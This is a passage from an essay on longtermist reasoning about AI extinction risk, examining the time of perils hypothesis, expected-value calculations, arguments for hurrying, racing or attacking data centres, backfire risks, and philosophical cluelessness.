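Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils* and a follow-up, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that a constant risk is the wrong model for AI. People face the risk of nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, whereas they may face the danger of superintelligence only once, when it arrives, or never if it turns out to be impossible.

Rendall also questions the assumption that the annual risk of extinction will stay constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a risk of 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the estimate for a century plausible but the one for 10,000 years much too low, since we cannot be nearly certain that the risk will never fall. He gives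 a 5% to 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign singleton, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said it was just his subjective judgement, though he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

A probability of that size is enough to change the result. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth

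0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 20 centuries.

If the chance of a safe future is 1%, the effort is worth about two centuries. That chance would have to be below one in 2,000 for the safe future to contribute less than the dangerous one.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point in general terms in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). Thorstad had concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replies that a probably false hypothesis can still account for most of the expected value. A critic who says the stakes are low has to show that a safe future is extremely improbable, or that some opposite possibility cancels out its expected value.

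He is right about the logic, but a claim doesn't deserve a 1% probability just because it sounds possible. In the 200-century example, the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000 within a century and stay that low for about a million years. We could expect something like Bostrom's billion years only if the risk fell to about one in ten million per century. People can easily invent equally detailed stories about the far future, and most of them must be extremely unlikely because they contradict each other.

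A slower decline in risk would also help. One reader of Chappell's essay objected that a long future requires an implausibly sudden fall in risk, then withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk in the Nth century could be about 1/N. If the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on, the expected number of centuries is infinite. But the total grows so slowly that it reaches only about 58 after a billion years. Over that time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about one and a half centuries. If the value of each century also grew linearly, the same effort would be worth about a million times the value of this century.

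For AI, at least, there is a specific reason to expect a lasting fall in risk. Work on the dangers of a singularity matters only if very powerful AI arrives, and a benign superintelligence might then end the other dangers. However, a sharp, temporary acceleration could cause a catastrophe without producing a system able to prevent later ones, and Thorstad doubts that growth would go much beyond such an acceleration. A world with several rival superintelligences might also stay dangerous for a long time. And a singleton powerful enough to suppress every threat for a million years could also suppress everyone who disagreed with it, so if its values were bad, its lasting control would be an existential catastrophe.

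### Hurry, race or attack

A large enough future can justify almost any policy that might protect it, including policies that contradict each other. Yudkowsky once wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible. In online essays of the late 1990s, he reasoned that if life has an objective purpose, a superintelligence could discover it, and that if life has none, nothing anyone does matters. He concluded that even a small chance of a purpose was reason enough to hurry. He later decided that a superintelligence would not pursue good ends unless its designers had built it to do so.

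A better argument for hurrying is that delay could cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If a successful singularity would end disease and ageing, a year's delay would mean all those deaths. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept the delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. Someone who expects a million safe years afterwards would lose only a millionth of the future by waiting a year, and should accept the delay for a reduction of one in a million. Whether the delay is justified can therefore depend on who is right about the size of the future.

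The West Point cadets' argument for racing also fits the pattern. A permanent tyranny imposed by a rival with superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe too, so even a small chance of it could seem to justify cutting corners.

Maxipok could also support a preventive war. Suppose that an attack on a rival's data centres started a war that killed a billion people but lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the attack would save ten billion lives in expectation. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He believes the danger is nearly certain, so his argument doesn't depend on small probabilities. But someone who thought the danger very unlikely could reach the same conclusion by assuming that enough future lives were at stake.

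### When small chances cancel

These calculations leave out the chance that the policy itself causes the catastrophe. If an action has a probability p of preventing extinction and a probability q of causing it, and the future is worth V, its expected value is

(p − q)V,

minus its ordinary costs. A larger V makes it more important to know which probability is greater but gives no help in finding out. In the example of the war, the attack lowers the risk by one in a million. If the fighting had a two in a million chance of causing extinction in some other way, the attack would cost ten billion lives in expectation, besides the billion people it killed.

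The two chances cancel when we have no more reason to expect one than the other, as with the driver who might hit a diplomat on the way to either shop. They no longer cancel when evidence supports a mechanism for one outcome but no comparable mechanism for the other. Seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, but accident records show that they save far more people than they kill.

There are no such records for AI catastrophes, and efforts to prevent them can plausibly backfire. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the development of human-level AI, partly because his warnings got many people interested in it. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so attract more investment. In some models of a race, even openness can increase the danger. The case for any measure therefore needs estimates of both p and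 q, and it is weak if the two are similar in size and nobody knows either well.

### Cluelessness about the long run

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem since James Lenman's paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. This seems good, but the woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost everything people do affects who meets whom and which children are born, so its effects may continue for as long as humanity does. Lenman concludes that we have almost no idea which of our actions have the best consequences overall.

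In a 2016 paper, Greaves replied that many cases are less troubling than this. The bandit had no reason to think that sparing the woman was more likely to lead to a tyrant than killing her, so the unknown effects cancelled out in expectation and he could judge by those he could foresee. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing deaths from malaria, for example, may affect population growth, which could be good or bad for later generations.

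Bostrom's own reasoning makes complex cluelessness hard to avoid. He writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower existential risk by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. If so, the same is presumably true of a treaty, a pause or a new research institute.

Chappell argues that we can largely ignore the possibility that we are clueless. Suppose we give some weight to the view that nobody can predict long-run effects, and some to the view that peace, education and good government tend to make the future better. The first view gives us no reason to choose one action over another, so we should act on the second. The young Yudkowsky treated the possibility that nothing matters in much the same way. His mistake was to overlook the possibility of a superintelligence indifferent to human beings, which should have affected his choice.

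A commenter on Chappell's essay raises a different objection, which applies if our probabilities are imprecise. Suppose the evidence about a policy supports only a range of effects, from raising the risk of extinction by three in a million to lowering it by four in a million. We give this view a weight of 90% and give the other 10% to a more optimistic view, in which the policy lowers the risk by one in a million. If we treated cluelessness as zero effect, the policy would lower the risk by 0.1 in a million on average, and we should adopt it. But if we keep the whole range, the average runs from an increase of 2.6 in a million to a reduction of 3.7 in a million, so we still cannot tell whether the policy helps.

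One response is to set aside effects that nobody can judge to be good or bad, and decide by the rest. This works for malaria nets, because they clearly help people alive today, whatever their effect on later generations. It works less well for AI policy, because a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people alive today. If we can't tell whether a policy makes that catastrophe more or less likely, we can't tell whether the policy helps people alive today.
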